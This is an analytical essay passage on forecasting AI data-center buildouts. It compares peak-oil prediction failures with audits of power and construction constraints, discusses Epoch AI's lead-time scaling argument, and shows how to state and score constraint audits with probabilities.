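People who would discount these audits can point to a long record of failed predictions about resources. Deming (2023) reviews the best-known, the geologist M. King Hubbert's forecast of American oil production, in *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory*. In 1956 Hubbert estimated that the country would produce 150 billion barrels in total, or 200 billion at most, and that output would peak between 1965 and 1970. It did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels a year, and had fallen to 1.8 billion by 2008. Then new technology reversed the decline. Output passed the old peak in 2018 and reached 4.5 billion barrels in 2019, more than 13 times Hubbert's main forecast for that year.

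Hubbert looked at two states whose oil output had already peaked, Ohio and Illinois. Ohio's production declined slowly after the 1890s. Illinois's production peaked, fell, and then rose to a second peak about four times as high, after geologists began exploring with seismographs in 1937. Despite this warning in his own data, Hubbert assumed that the whole country would follow Ohio, in effect assuming that nobody would find another workaround like seismic exploration.

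Forecasts of a world oil peak did no better. Project Syndicate's *Has oil production peaked* criticizes peak oil theorists for repeatedly pushing back the predicted date without seriously asking why they had been wrong. Smil (2020), in *Peak Oil, a Specimen Case of Apocalyptic Thinking*, expects people who trust models over reality to keep making the same mistake.

The comparison with data centers arguably favors the optimists even more. Oil reserves run down as people use them, but a turbine factory can make as many turbines next year as this year, and its owner can build another factory. Epoch AI adds that power experts might be too gloomy because they learned the business during decades of flat demand, and the AI boom is only a few years old. Companies also want cheap power, so they have a reason to complain about a shortage even when they could pay to avoid it.

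But Hubbert's forecast looked right for 38 years before new technology proved it wrong. An investor who used it in 1970 to predict output in 1990 would have got the direction right, and a developer whose data center is due in 18 months can't wait for a new technology. The optimists' record also depends on which predictions people remember. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive by 1990, and famously lost. Katherine Kiel and two other economists later found that Simon would have won only 38% of such bets between 1900 and 2008.

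Builders have made the opposite error from the critics, giving dates that were too early. Musk announced a gigawatt at Colossus 2 about five months too early, and Crusoe moved Abilene's completion date back by several months. A forecast that discounts the critics but accepts the builders' dates would be biased toward early completion.

It makes sense to discount the second of the three steps, the chance that no workaround exists. An auditor who has found no workaround should ask how often earlier auditors said the same and were wrong. Cutting every audit's conclusion by the same percentage makes less sense, because that would also weaken conclusions about a blocked pipeline or an export ban.

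### The case that limits tighten with scale

The opposing view is that builders have used up the easy workarounds, so success at one gigawatt is a poor guide to success at ten. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* makes the most detailed argument for this, listing what a company must do to get more computing at each level of spending.

| What the company has to do | Spending | Lead time |
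|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in spending. Investors are also unwilling to increase spending a thousandfold at once when returns are uncertain, so they scale up in steps and wait to see how each pays off. On earlier trends, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing around 2030. Epoch AI's best guess, allowing for longer lead times, was 2035.

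The 2035 date looks too late. OpenAI, the essay's example, had about $15 billion worth of computing. Reaching a trillion dollars means multiplying that by 67, or 1.8 tenfold steps. At one year of delay per tenfold step, 2030 becomes about 2032. To get 2035, the delays have to accumulate from one round of investment to the next, as they would if a company finished each project before starting another. But xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 five months before Colossus 1 reached its full size. Epoch AI also acknowledged that xAI had built Colossus 1 far faster than usual and that the added lead time could be half of Epoch's estimate.

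The underlying pattern shows up at xAI's two sites, however. Colossus 1 reached 100,000 H100-equivalents 131 days after work began, and Colossus 2 reached 1,112,000 after 472 days. Colossus 2 took 341 days longer to reach eleven times the capacity, close to the year that Epoch AI's rule predicts. Two sites from one builder are very little evidence, but they are the cleanest comparison available because xAI used much the same methods at both.

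Longer construction times slow growth only if builders don't start earlier to compensate. So far they have mostly kept up. Epoch AI's trend line for the largest site reaches about 1.46 million H100-equivalents at the end of November 2026, and its estimate for Colossus 2 was 1.475 million. But the essay was mainly about a company's total computing, and most sites that opened in 2026 were under way before it appeared, so its argument has not yet been tested. According to Epoch AI, growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter has slowed from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year. Any further slowdown since 2024 is too small to be statistically significant.

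Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) identifies another workaround that may run out. OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, so they could grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share. Suppose they start at 20% and quadruple their computing every year while the world's triples:

After 2.5 years: 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^2.5 = 41%

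After 5 years: 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^5 = 84%

After that they can grow only as fast as total production. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Even without that, it doesn't expect progress to stop, because chips would keep improving and companies could keep training new models with the computing power they already have.

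The same problem arises with on-site power. The entire order book of Solaris, xAI's main turbine supplier, was 1.7 GW, about a sixth of what a 10 GW site would need. An auditor can therefore ask of each workaround whether ten times as much of it exists. In the three-step example, suppose that the chance of having no workaround rises from 0.3 to 0.7 at 10 GW, and the chance of having no slack from 0.6 to 0.8:

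0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.50

The chance of a delay has tripled, although the shortage is no more certain than before. These numbers are also guesses, but they show why a forecaster can discount an objection to a 1 GW site and still take the same objection seriously at 10 GW. Epoch AI has published arguments on both sides, and its essay on American power treats single-site training runs of 4 to 16 GW as a harder question than the national supply. Epoch AI still doubts that power would stop such runs, because companies could split the training across several sites.

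### What an audit should state

Project Syndicate points out that predicting only that oil will peak someday is close to a tautology. A useful prediction of scarcity has to include when the peak will come, how much oil people will want by then, and how output will fall afterward. A constraint audit needs similar detail. The illustrative example below concerns Project Jupiter, which Oracle promised to deliver in the first half of 2027.

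| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Less than 100 MW of IT power running |
| Date | June 30, 2027 |
| Route | No gas reaches the fuel cells, because the pipeline has no approved route |
| Workarounds considered | Another pipeline route, gas delivered by truck, a grid connection |
| Probability | 90% that the site falls short, 80% that it falls short mainly for lack of gas |

An auditor who gives separate probabilities for a delay and for its cause gets credit only for the first if Jupiter is late because Oracle runs out of money. If the site opens on time with trucked gas, which was on the auditor's list of workarounds, the auditor misjudged a known option. If it opens with a workaround that wasn't on the list, the auditor missed that option, and their next claim that no workaround exists deserves less trust.

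An audit should also name the source that will measure the result, and predict a shortfall large enough for that source to detect. For sites that set a record, Epoch AI expects its dates to be within three months and its computing capacities within a factor of 1.3 about 80% of the time. For other sites, the margins are six months and a factor of 1.5. An auditor who predicts a delay of only two months would therefore need a statement from the operator. The Jupiter example does not have this problem, because 100 MW is a small fraction of the planned 2.5 GW.

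A standard way to score the probability is to square its distance from the result, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better:

90%, and the site falls short: (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01

90%, and the site is on time: (0 − 0.9)² = 0.81

50%, either way: 0.25

An auditor's score is meaningful only over many audits, including those that found nothing wrong, because the false alarm rate can't be calculated without them. Suppose auditors checked 40 sites three months before their due dates, and 20 turned out to be late and 20 on time. If the auditors had found cooling missing at 14 of the late sites and 2 of the others, the measured likelihood ratio would be 7. One more false alarm would reduce it to 4.7, so even 40 sites would give only a rough estimate.
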